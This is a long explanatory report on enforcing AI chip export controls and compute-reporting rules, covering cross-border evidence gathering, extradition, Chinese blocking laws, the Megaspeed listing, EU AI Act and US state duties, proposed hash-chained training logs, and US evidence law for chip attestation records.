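Under a policy adopted in October 2022, BIS puts a company on the Unverified List, which restricts its access to US goods, if the company's government blocks a check for 60 days. After another 60 days, BIS can move the company to the Entity List, where the restrictions are much tighter. This puts pressure on a company that still wants US goods, but it does not reveal where the server is.

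### Getting the logs

US prosecutors usually seek logs held abroad through mutual legal assistance. They send a request through the Justice Department to the other country's central authority, which asks its own police or courts to obtain the evidence. This often takes many months. The United States has a mutual legal assistance treaty with Malaysia and an agreement with China, but China can refuse a request that it thinks would harm its sovereignty or security. Singapore can provide assistance under its own statute.

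Other laws can be faster, but each of them leaves out some of the companies that might hold the log.

| Law | Who can use it | Who has to respond | Would it help with this server? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US CLOUD Act (2018) | US authorities | Communications and cloud providers under US jurisdiction | Yes, if a US cloud provider stores the log |
| Budapest Convention on Cybercrime | Authorities in member states | Other member states, and companies or people within their territory | Not in Singapore or China, which have not joined |
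| EU e-Evidence Regulation | Authorities in participating EU states with a criminal case | Service providers that offer services in the EU | Only if an EU state is investigating the case |

The CLOUD Act requires a provider to hand over data it controls, even if they are stored abroad. If the Singapore operator keeps its log with a US cloud company, a US court can order that company to produce the log. The Act is much less useful if the only copy is on the operator's own disk. NVIDIA's records are easier to obtain, because US authorities can demand them under ordinary US law wherever the chips are. In May 2025, investigators asked NVIDIA for its records of sales to Megaspeed.

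The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime covers electronic evidence of any crime, including fraud and export offences. Its most useful provision here lets one member ask another to make a company promptly preserve its data, for at least 60 days, while a formal request goes through.

The EU e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since 18 August 2026, lets a prosecutor in one EU state send an order for data directly to a provider's representative in another, wherever the data are stored. The provider normally has ten days to respond, or eight hours in an emergency, and can be fined up to 2 per cent of its worldwide turnover. A Dutch prosecutor with a suitable criminal case could therefore demand a log stored in Singapore from an operator that sells cloud services in Europe. BIS itself could not use the regulation.

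All these methods may produce a log that a US court will not accept, since admissibility is a separate question.

### Extradition and dual criminality

Extradition usually requires dual criminality, meaning the alleged conduct must be a crime in both countries. The offences can have different names. Taking goods by deceit might be "wire fraud" in the United States and "false representation" in Singapore, but it is a crime in both. Breaking a US export licence, however, may not be a crime in a country that does not control the same goods.

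Lim Yong Nam's case illustrates the problem. US prosecutors accused Lim, a Singaporean, of helping to send 6,000 radio modules from the United States to Iran through Singapore. Some of the modules later turned up in bombs in Iraq. In 2012 Singapore's High Court released him because the allegations did not meet the dual criminality test. Two years later he travelled to Indonesia, which arrested and eventually extradited him. He pleaded guilty in Washington and received a 40-month sentence in 2017.

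Prosecutors had more success in the case of Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer. They accused her of lying to the bank HSBC about the company's business in Iran. Canada no longer had similar sanctions on Iran, but in 2020 a Canadian judge ruled that the alleged conduct would still be fraud in Canada. The United States dropped its extradition request in 2021 after making a deal with her, so no court decided whether she was guilty.

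A US prosecutor seeking to extradite someone in the Aperia case would therefore do better to allege fraud on Dell than a breach of ECRA. The drawback is that a country normally may try an extradited person only for the offences covered by the extradition, so the prosecutor could not simply add an ECRA charge once the defendant was in New York.

Malaysia's permit requirement could help for the same reason. It makes certain exports of AI chips an offence under Malaysian law, so a court in Kuala Lumpur is more likely to find that a US smuggling charge has a Malaysian equivalent. The requirement would not help against an engineer who altered the location check on a server that never left the building, unless Malaysia also made such tampering a crime.

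### China's laws and its security concerns

Chinese officials dispute that US controls are a neutral security measure. When BIS added more than 50 Chinese companies to the Entity List in March 2025, a foreign ministry spokesman said the move "seriously violates international law", according to ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reports that Beijing has described the Chip Security Act and two related bills as attempts to turn trade and technology into weapons.

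China's objection to unilateral rules is not entirely consistent. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need a Chinese licence for some goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths accounted for at least 0.1 per cent of their value. The rule relied on much the same idea as the US controls on foreign-made goods. China suspended it for a year in November 2025.

Chinese law also restricts what companies can tell foreign investigators. The Data Security Law of 2021 bars anyone in China from giving data stored there to a foreign court or law-enforcement agency without official approval. In serious cases, the authorities can impose a fine of up to 5 million yuan and close the business. A 2018 law on international legal assistance in criminal cases bars people and organisations in China from giving evidence to foreign criminal investigators without approval. Beijing sees these laws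 as a way to make foreign governments use official channels rather than pressure individual companies.

The operator of a server in Shenzhen could break Chinese law by sending the server's usage log to BIS. Sending the log to NVIDIA is less clearly an offence, because NVIDIA is not a law-enforcement agency, but a cautious lawyer would worry if NVIDIA had promised to pass it to BIS.

Blocking laws forbid people to comply with certain foreign measures. Under rules that China's Ministry of Commerce issued in 2021, Chinese companies must report foreign laws that improperly stop them from trading with third countries, and the ministry can order them not to comply. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of the same year prohibits organisations and individuals from carrying out discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese citizens or companies. A victim can sue for damages in a Chinese court, so a distributor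 with an office in Shanghai might face a US penalty if it supplies a customer and a Chinese lawsuit if it refuses. A revised Foreign Trade Law, in force since March 2026, gives the government wider powers to restrict trade with foreign companies that cut off Chinese ones.

US courts do not automatically excuse someone caught between US and Chinese law. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld fines of $50,000 a day against three Chinese banks that had refused to produce records for an investigation into North Korean sanctions. The banks argued that they had to wait for Chinese approval. But the banks had US business they did not want to lose, and the operator in Shenzhen may have none.

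China also sees location verification as a possible threat. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip NVIDIA had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator pointed to calls in the US Congress for chips that could report their location. NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors. Chinese law requires suppliers of network products to get users' consent before collecting their information, and amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, widened the government's power to act against foreign organisations that endanger China's networks. A Chinese operator who disabled a location check could therefore say that he was protecting his data, and a Chinese court seems very unlikely to agree with a US prosecutor that this was tampering.

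### Trade restrictions as a substitute for arrest

When BIS cannot reach a person, it can try to cut off a company's supplies. On 23 November 2026 it added Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List. Suppliers now need a licence to send them anything subject to the EAR, and Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) reported that BIS will presume that licence applications should be refused.

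Listing a company is much easier than convicting it. According to Katten's *U.S. Bureau Of Industry And Security Amends Export Administration Regulations* (2025), the government needs only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that a company poses a significant risk to US national security or foreign policy. It does not have to prove that the company diverted a chip, so listing is useful when the evidence is abroad, but it is also more likely to punish the wrong company. One of the seven listed companies is Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Alibaba says that Apex has never diverted restricted chips and that it will challenge the decision.

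The scope of the listing is also in dispute. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reported that a former US official, Chris McGuire, had noticed that the listing lacked a footnote that usually extends such bans to foreign-made goods containing US technology. BIS replied that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now unlawful, wherever it was made. BIS probably has the better argument on AI chips, because its worldwide rule already covers foreign-made ones. McGuire's point may matter more for ordinary servers and parts.

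Delay is a more serious weakness. NVIDIA put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list in June 2025, but BIS did not list the company until 17 months later. ABC Color cites US press reports that Megaspeed bought more than $800 million of chips for Malaysia between July 2025 and February 2026. If those reports are right, Megaspeed could still get chips after NVIDIA refused to sell to it, perhaps from resellers.

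Listing a company also does not recover the chips it already has. According to Bloomberg figures in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, Megaspeed's affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of NVIDIA hardware by November 2025. The affiliates may now struggle to get spare parts, but the chips will keep working for years. Lenders could put more pressure on the group than suppliers can. *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reported that Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary, had pledged its whole business to Apex as security for a loan. If Speedmatrix defaulted, transferring its servers to Apex would probably require a US licence.

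Officers posted abroad can find problems before a company is blacklisted. BIS has long stationed export control officers in a few foreign cities, including Singapore, where they can build relationships with local police and visit data centres at short notice. They still depend on the host country's consent, and a single officer may cover several countries. Singapore and the United States are now working on a way to share more information and make US checks easier. That would have been valuable in the Megaspeed case, provided that Washington also shared information with Singapore.

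Host-country permits are more promising, because local customs officers can enforce them on their own. Malaysia's trade ministry says that Speedmatrix may import its own servers and chips but cannot export them. The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed* reported that Malaysian customs had intercepted at least five illicit shipments of high-end chips in 2026. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) noted that Malaysia also plans to make data centres disclose their AI chip imports and electricity use. The two figures would be a useful check on each other, because 200 servers said to run all day should use a predictable amount of power, while replicas would use none.

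The US has given these governments a strong reason to cooperate. Since 19 November 2026, most shipments of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil have needed a US licence. In reviewing applications, BIS considers the country's own export controls and its cooperation on enforcement. The rule also includes a warning that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions. Shipments to buyers with US headquarters or a US parent need no licence if the exporter files monthly reports listing the items, quantities and recipients.

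The rule also makes exporters collect some evidence before they ship, so BIS has less to obtain from abroad. An exporter that wants to show it did not know about a prohibited use must obtain details of how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre refuses, BIS presumes that the exporter knew, unless the exporter resolves the doubt first. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) sums up the effect as "Silence counts against the seller." BIS cannot force a data centre in Malaysia to answer questions, but it can make answering them a condition of getting more chips.

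However, the same rule may have weakened record-keeping at some sites, because it abolished Data Center Validated End User status, which required holders to keep inventory logs.

The November rule also applies to chips that never move, because Chinese companies can rent computing power in Malaysia over the internet. It requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre, or to keep using them there, if the data centre will give companies from China and other embargoed countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", equal to 758 H100 chips. If the Kuala Lumpur company's 1,600 chips are H100s, it could rent 757 of them, or 47 per cent of its capacity, to Chinese customers without crossing the threshold. That share also appears to be just under the 50 per cent test that BIS applies under an older rule.

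A location check cannot detect this kind of violation, because every chip is where the licence requires it to be. The main evidence is the usage log. In the original example, the edited log named a Malaysian customer for all forty servers. If the real customer was Chinese and the company was already renting out 500 other chips to Chinese firms, the 320 chips in those servers would take it over the limit, and the false name would conceal an export violation. BIS would need Malaysia's help, or the company's consent, to see the original log.

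## Compute records under the EU AI Act and US state laws

The usage log in Kuala Lumpur exists only because an export licence requires it. AI safety laws give some developers a separate reason to record their computing, even if nobody has exported or altered a chip. The EU AI Act requires developers to document how much computing they used to train a model, and the European Commission can fine them for a false figure. California, New York and Illinois base duties on the same quantity, but none of their statutes requires a developer to report it.

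The US federal government went further in 2023, when Executive Order 14110 required reporting on large training runs. According to Ansari, the order also covered cloud providers whose clusters exceeded 10²⁰ operations per second and had fast enough networking. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

### Training compute in the EU

Article 53 of the AI Act applies to companies that put a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever they are based. They must "draw up and keep up-to-date the technical documentation" (quoted in the online guide *EU AI Act*) and be able to give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. An annex requires the documentation to include the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the amount of training data, the training time, the energy consumption and the computing used. Open-source models are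 exempt unless they pose systemic risk.

*Article 51* of the EU AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations in total. *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or of knowing that it will, and to include the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold. The developer may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk if nobody has notified it about the model.

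According to Recital 112, an explanatory passage in the Act that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, developers allocate computing before training starts. They can therefore usually tell before training finishes whether a model will pass the threshold.

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 describe two ways to estimate the total. The first multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed the chips achieved. The second uses the model itself:

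operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where tokens are the pieces of text, usually words or parts of words, that the model processed in training. The guidelines allow an error of up to 30 per cent, so a developer does not need a perfect count.

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. Article 101 lets it fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules on general-purpose models or for answering a demand with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The developer must have acted intentionally or negligently, so a carelessly misreported figure can lead to a fine. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since 2 August 2026.

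### Event logs for high-risk systems

The AI Act also requires logs of how certain AI systems behave in use. Under Article 12, high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, must record events automatically. The logs should help people trace malfunctions and monitor the system after its sale, but they do not have to show how much computing went into training the underlying model.

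Articles 19 and 26 require the supplier and the organisation using the system to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. By comparison, US export rules generally require records to be kept for five years. The EU duties have not begun, and the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems used in areas such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for those in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

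National authorities will enforce most of these duties. A company that gives them misleading information can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1 per cent of its turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. A developer that has lied about training compute cannot defend itself with perfect event logs, because those logs don't show how much compute it used for training.

### California, New York and Illinois

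The three state laws apply to "frontier models", which are trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Fine-tuning and other later training by the developer count towards the total. The strictest duties apply to "large frontier developers", which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

California's SB 53 (California Legislature, *Artificial intelligence models*, 2025) requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report covering matters such as its release date, intended uses and risk assessment results. The report does not have to include the amount of computing used.

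SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own plan. Neither rule applies to a statement that was reasonable and made in good faith. A false compute figure is therefore not automatically a violation, but it could be one if the developer used it to mislead people about risk. Only California's Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, which applies only to large developers and is at most $1 million per violation.

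New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same false-statement rule. The Governor signed its final amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Before the amendment, the limits were $10 million and $30 million, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

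New York could still ask for compute figures without another statute. The amendment introduced in the New York State Assembly (2026) requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The statement must include names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the office decides what else it must contain. The office may also make rules that require further reports. It can fine a developer $1,000 for each day the developer leaves false information uncorrected.

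Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has similar rules on false statements and disclosure, and also takes effect on 1 January 2027. From 2028 it will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. California and New York have no equivalent requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must get all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. Penalties match New York's, and failing to arrange an audit is a violation.

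Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the audits as a move from relying on developers' own documents to independent verification, which is only partly true for compute thresholds. The law requires an audit only if a developer is already above 10²⁶ operations, so a company that falsely claims its only large model is below the threshold will not hire an auditor who might discover the lie. The audit is more useful if the company has acknowledged one frontier model, because the auditor then has a reason to ask whether the company has trained others and to see the cluster logs.

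California has begun to regulate AI auditors instead of requiring this kind of audit. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes a law enacted in September 2026 that creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, anyone who sells or conducts a "covered" AI audit must first register. Auditors must sign and date a statement that they followed the law's rules, and may not take an audit if they have an interest that would impair their independence. The state can remove auditors who break the rules from the register and refer them to the Attorney General.

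The register may have little immediate effect on compute records. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version defined a covered audit as one that a state statute requires, and SB 53 does not require any. During negotiations over SB 53, the legislature dropped a plan for independent audits starting in 2030.

### A misreported training run

Suppose a developer with a turnover of €2 billion trains a model on 5,000 H100 chips and offers it in the EU and all three states. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second and achieves 40 per cent of that in training. The cluster therefore performs

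5,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second.

The cluster logs show training for 6.5 million seconds, or about 75 days, which amounts to 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. But the developer's EU documentation lists 8 × 10²⁴, which the cluster would have reached after 46 days.

The developer should have notified the Commission. Training passed 10²⁵ operations on day 58, so the latest possible deadline was day 72, before the run had finished. If the developer had planned a 75-day run from the start, the deadline was much earlier. Its documentation is also wrong, because the total in the logs is 62.5 per cent above the reported one, which exceeds the 30 per cent margin allowed. It has probably also neglected the extra duties for models with systemic risk, such as assessing and reducing those risks. Repeating the reported figure when the Commission demands information would be a further violation.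 The maximum fine would be €60 million, or 3 per cent of turnover.

The same report breaks no compute-related duty in the three states, because even the true total is only 13 per cent of their threshold.

| Law | Threshold | Duties broken by reporting 8 × 10²⁴ | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notification, accurate documentation and probably the systemic-risk duties | European Commission | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
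| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | None | Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | None | Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | None | Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |

If every number were ten times larger, the developer would report 8 × 10²⁵ operations when its logs supported 1.3 × 10²⁶. The state laws would then require the documents it had failed to publish, and from 2028 Illinois would also require an audit. The developer would violate these laws by omitting the documents and the audit, not by reporting the false figure. If its revenue were below $500 million, it would face no civil penalty under SB 53 or its counterparts for the missing report.

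Proving the true total would take more than one record. Logs of chip-hours show that 5,000 chips were busy for 75 days, but not how much computing they did. The developer could say that the chips achieved only 25 per cent of their peak speed, which would make 8 × 10²⁴ roughly correct. Training logs could test that claim, because the two totals imply different amounts of training data. If the model has 200 billion parameters, the higher total implies about 10.8 trillion tokens and the lower one about 6.7 trillion. Because the EU documentation must describe the data and the training time as well as the amount of computing, a developer who falsifies one number may have to falsify several.

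The H100 also has counters that track its operations. Ansari considers them the weakest basis for metering when someone is determined to cheat, because NVIDIA designed them for debugging.

Electricity bills would be harder for the developer to change. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, the cluster would use about 12,600 megawatt-hours in 75 days but only 7,800 in 46. However, Ansari notes that power data alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, and that no published study gives the rate of false alarms. The developer could therefore claim it used the cluster for other computing in the last 29 days.

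It could also admit the full 75 days but argue that some of the work did not count. That might be an honest mistake, for example if it left out the computing it used to generate artificial training data, which Recital 111 of the Act includes in the total along with fine-tuning. The mistake could still be negligent, but the Commission would have less reason to impose a large fine than if somebody had deleted a month of logs.

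The Commission could demand all these records from the developer, but Article 91 is addressed to the model's provider, so it might not bind an outside cloud company that holds the originals. The three state laws do not give attorneys general a special right to inspect cluster logs, so attorneys general would have to rely on their general subpoena powers. A US federal false-statement charge would need a link to a federal agency, which a report to the Commission would not normally provide.

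An engineer who ran the cluster might be the best source. SB 53's special whistleblower protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents, which may exclude someone who only maintains servers. California's general whistleblower law can still protect that engineer, but only if the disclosure meets that law's conditions.

### Should the law require sealed logs?

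None of these four laws requires hardware attestation or tamper-evident logs of training compute. The EU requires an accurate total but doesn't specify how to preserve the measurements behind it. A developer outside the EU must normally appoint a representative there to keep a copy of the technical documentation for ten years. That copy could preserve a false total long after the developer had routinely deleted the cluster logs.

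When California's Department of Technology reviews SB 53's definitions each year, it must consider whether outsiders can verify which models they cover. Illinois requires some summaries in a machine-readable format to make developers' claims easier to check, but the format doesn't show whether a summary is true.

A better rule would require developers to record training in a hash chain and send the latest fingerprint to a regulator every day. The 75-day run would produce 75 fingerprints of 32 bytes each, or 2,400 bytes in total, which is less than a page of text. If the developer later cut the log to 46 days, the regulator would hold 29 fingerprints with no matching entries. Honest developers could also show that they had not invented an explanation after an investigation began. In the EU, a qualified electronic seal could affect who has to prove that a record is unaltered.

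A hash chain cannot expose false original entries or chips that the developer never logged, so inspectors would need to check it against other records, such as invoices and power data, and ideally against attestation records from the chips. The duty should not depend on the developer's own estimate of its training compute, or it would fail in the same way as the Illinois audit. It could instead depend on the size of the cluster, as part of the 2023 executive order did, but the threshold would have to be much lower than the order's 10²⁰ operations per second. The 5,000 chips in the example reach only a twentieth of that at full speed.

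Developers would object to the cost. Storing fingerprints is cheap, but collecting reliable logs from several clouds and paying outsiders to check them is not. Suppose, for illustration, that an hour on one chip cost $2 and a logging and checking system cost $500,000. The example run would cost about $18 million, and the system would add less than 3 per cent. That seems reasonable for a large run, but the same system would be a heavy burden on a university training small models. Governments would also have costs. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reported a state estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version of the auditor register alone.

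The risk to trade secrets is a more serious objection, because detailed logs can reveal a model's size, how often training failed and which experiments a company chose to repeat. A daily fingerprint reveals almost none of this if each entry includes a random number, which stops anyone from guessing the contents and testing the guess. The secrets are at risk only when an inspector opens the log. Illinois has a sensible precedent for inspections. Developers there may require auditors to review material at the developer's premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The rule should not let developers withhold the entries needed to calculate the total.

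Customer privacy matters most when a cloud company keeps the log. The company may have to delete personal data that a hash chain is designed to preserve. It can reduce this conflict by storing names in a separate file and only customer numbers and chip-hours in the chain. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim under which cloud providers would count each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings near a threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. But a developer could split the example run equally between two clouds, and each would record only 6.5 × 10²⁴ operations. To detect the split, a regulator would need to know that both accounts belonged to the same company, so the law could not keep customers completely anonymous.

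## An attestation record as evidence in a US court

Regulators can demand a log or a location check, but neither will help convict anyone unless a court admits it as evidence. Suppose US prosecutors have managed to bring the Kuala Lumpur company and its site manager to trial in California, charged with sending the forty servers to China. Their case starts with one chip. On the night of 9 March, a landmark server in Singapore sent the chip a fresh random number. The signed reply normally came back after 4 milliseconds, but this one took 30. The chip did not reply the next night and has not replied since.

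NVIDIA's computers stored the random number, the signature and the timings, and a program marked the chip as failed. Weeks later, an NVIDIA analyst wrote to BIS that the chip had probably left Malaysia. Malaysian police copied the edited usage log from the company's disk. US evidence law treats these items differently, depending mainly on whether a machine or a person produced them.

### Proving that the record is genuine

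Prosecutors have to authenticate each item, which means giving the jury enough evidence to find that it is what they claim. This is a low threshold, and testimony from a witness who knows about the item is often enough. Under Rule 901(b)(9) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, prosecutors can also authenticate a machine's output with evidence that describes the process or system behind it and shows that it "produces an accurate result".

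An NVIDIA engineer could testify about the late reply, explaining how the challenge works and how the company checks signatures. The engineer should spend at least as long on the landmark server's clock, because the chip's signature covers the random number but not the travel time, which the server measured. An error of 1 millisecond in the round trip changes the calculated distance by 100 km, so prosecutors would need records showing that the clock was accurate and that the landmark was in Singapore.

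Since December 2017, a written certificate has been able to replace an engineer's testimony in court that a record is authentic. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generates. Joseph's *Self-Authentication of Electronic Evidence* includes app data and a security system's entry and exit records among its examples. A qualified person must sign the certificate, which must give the evidence of the system's accuracy that they would have given in court. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file. Its certificate must describe a "process of digital identification", which usually means comparing the hashes of the original and the copy. Under both rules, prosecutors must give the defence written notice and a chance to inspect the record and the certificate.

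NVIDIA would therefore supply a 902(13) certificate for the landmark's records, and the police officer who copied the disk would supply a 902(14) certificate for the log. The officer's certificate would show that the copy matches the disk, not that the disk's contents are true. Signing it in Malaysia also poses a problem, so it may be safer to fly the officer to California. Rule 902(12), which covers certificates signed abroad, applies only "in a civil case", according to GovInfo's *Rule 902* (2014).

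Courts have rejected certificates that did not show the records were reliable. A 2026 essay in the Texas Law Review, *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, examined 19 federal opinions that discussed the rule between January 2020 and April 2026. In seven of them, the court excluded the evidence or found that it should have been excluded. A Mississippi court refused to treat movement data from a UPS truck as self-authenticating because the certificates did not address the accuracy of the system. A New York court declined to admit spreadsheets of encrypted messages wholesale because the government's certificate did "nothing to establish the origins or reliability" of the information. The same objection would apply if an NVIDIA clerk certified only that a printout was a true copy of the company's database.

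Other courts require less technical knowledge from a witness. In 2025 the Eighth Circuit accepted testimony from a woman who had used an Apple AirTag to track missing mail, although she did not know how the device worked. Judges can also take judicial notice of a system's accuracy, which means accepting it without proof, as the committee note in Justia's *Rule 902* confirms. They are unlikely to do so for timed replies from AI chips, because few people outside the industry have heard of this technique.

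The Texas essay describes no signed attestation records from chips. It studies only opinions that cite one rule, so a court may have ruled on hardware attestation in an opinion it doesn't cover. Still, lawyers in the first trials involving these records will probably have to argue from cases about trucks, phones and AirTags.

### Why most machine output is not hearsay

Hearsay is a statement made outside the trial that a party offers as proof that the statement is true. Courts generally exclude it because the other side cannot question the person who made it. The rules define a statement as a person's assertion, so a reading that a machine produces by itself is usually not hearsay, even if it is wrong.

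The leading case on location is *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015). The defendant, charged with illegally re-entering the United States, said that border agents had arrested him on the Mexican side. One agent had noted the coordinates from a handheld GPS device, and prosecutors showed the jury a Google Earth image with a marker at that point. The Ninth Circuit held that the marker was not hearsay because the software had placed it automatically from the coordinates, so no person had made the assertion. A marker that a person had placed and labelled by hand would have been hearsay. The court treated possible software errors as a question of authentication, which the defendant had not raised.

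The decision binds federal trial courts in California and helps the prosecution use the stored timings as evidence. It should also cover the program's "failed" mark, if the program only compared the reply time with a fixed limit. But if an employee typed the chip's site into the same database as "Kuala Lumpur, Hall 2", that entry is a person's statement, much like a marker placed by hand.

Prosecutors could usually get the entry admitted under the exception for business records. They would have to show that someone with knowledge supplied the information at about the time of the event, and that the company made and kept such records as a regular practice. The defence could still object that the source or method was untrustworthy. A certificate can establish the facts prosecutors must show, but the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) mentions recent cases in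 which prosecutors tried and failed to use tribal records in this way.

Software counted the chip-hours in the usage log, but a person entered the customer's name. If prosecutors offer the Malaysian name to show that it is false, the hearsay rule does not apply, because they are not asking the jury to believe it. If they recover an earlier version naming a Chinese firm and want the jury to believe that name, they need an exemption from the rule or an exception to it. This is fairly easy against the company, because what its employees say or write as part of their jobs is admissible against it. The site manager can object that a colleague's entry is not his own statement, so prosecutors would have to rely on the business records exception against him.

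The business records exception to the hearsay rule does not normally cover documents prepared for litigation. NVIDIA routinely checks chips every night, so the exception could cover records of those checks. The exception is less likely to cover the message that the company's analyst wrote to BIS because she suspected a crime.

### The right to question the analyst

The analyst's letter also raises a problem under the Sixth Amendment, which gives a criminal defendant the right to confront the witnesses against him. The Supreme Court applies this right to "testimonial" statements, which are roughly those made to provide evidence for a prosecution.

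In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), prosecutors used sworn certificates from a state laboratory to prove that a powder was cocaine. The Court held 5–4 that the defendant had a right to question the analysts. In *Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011), the analyst who had signed a blood-alcohol report was on unpaid leave, so the state had a colleague testify who had neither performed nor watched the test. The Court rejected the state's argument that the absent analyst had merely copied a number from a machine, because he had also certified that the sample arrived with its seal intact and that he had followed the proper procedure. Justice Sotomayor noted in a separate opinion that the case would have been different if the state had offered only the machine's printout.

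On this reasoning, prosecutors can probably introduce the raw timings without calling the analyst. If they want the jury to hear her conclusion that the chip had left Malaysia, she has to appear and answer questions about it.

*Melendez-Diaz* allows an official to certify, without testifying, that a copy of a record is genuine, but not that a search of the files found nothing. If an NVIDIA employee certified that the database contained no replies after 9 March, that would be close to certifying an empty search, so prosecutors should expect to call the employee as a witness. NVIDIA could reduce the problem by having its server log each missed reply automatically, so that the jury could see a machine-made entry for every night.

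The analyst may have changed jobs by the time of the trial. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Court held that a substitute expert cannot present an absent analyst's testimonial findings as the basis for his own opinion. According to the agenda for the May 2026 meeting of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), many lower courts now stop experts from relying on such findings at all, although Rule 703 allows experts to rely on inadmissible hearsay. A second NVIDIA analyst should therefore reach her own conclusion from the stored timings. If NVIDIA kept the data file, reanalyzing it is easier than retesting a blood sample.

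The confrontation right applies only to criminal prosecutions. BIS can seek a civil penalty before an administrative law judge, who does not apply the courts' rules of evidence and can decide how much weight the analyst's letter deserves.

### Expert opinion and the stalled rule on AI evidence

The analyst would testify as an expert under Rule 702. The judge must find it more likely than not that her specialized knowledge will help the jury, that she has enough data, that her methods are reliable and that she has applied them reliably to this case. This standard is higher than the one for authentication. A single reply that took 30 milliseconds would be weak evidence of the chip's location, because the chip could have sent it from either Kuala Lumpur or Shenzhen. Timings from several landmarks over several weeks would give her more data. Judges also consider a method's known error rate, so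 NVIDIA would need to know how often chips that have not moved fail the check.

According to the Texas essay, a New York court suggested in a 2021 case about food-benefit transactions that an algorithm's output would need an expert report but the underlying transaction data would not. By analogy, a lay witness might introduce the reply times, but an expert should explain any map of where the chip could have been.

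In August 2025 the federal judiciary proposed a new Rule 707, which would have applied Rule 702's reliability tests to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offered without an expert. The draft exempted simple scientific instruments, but it might well have covered location checks. According to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group, objected that the rule could cover ordinary geolocation data.

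In May 2026 the committee narrowed the draft to products of artificial intelligence and then decided not to advance it. The narrowed version would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. It defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions" for human-defined objectives. A program that compares a reply time with a fixed limit arguably makes a decision, although few engineers would call it AI. A model that learns from network traffic to predict which chips have moved would fit the definition much more clearly. Experts at a committee meeting on 15 October struggled to separate AI output from ordinary software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026).

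The rule could not take effect before December 2029 and may never do so. In *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, Overley (2026) reported on 3 November that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin favours applying hearsay law instead when non-experts repeat an AI system's conclusions. Furman thinks the hearsay rule is a poor fit because its remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

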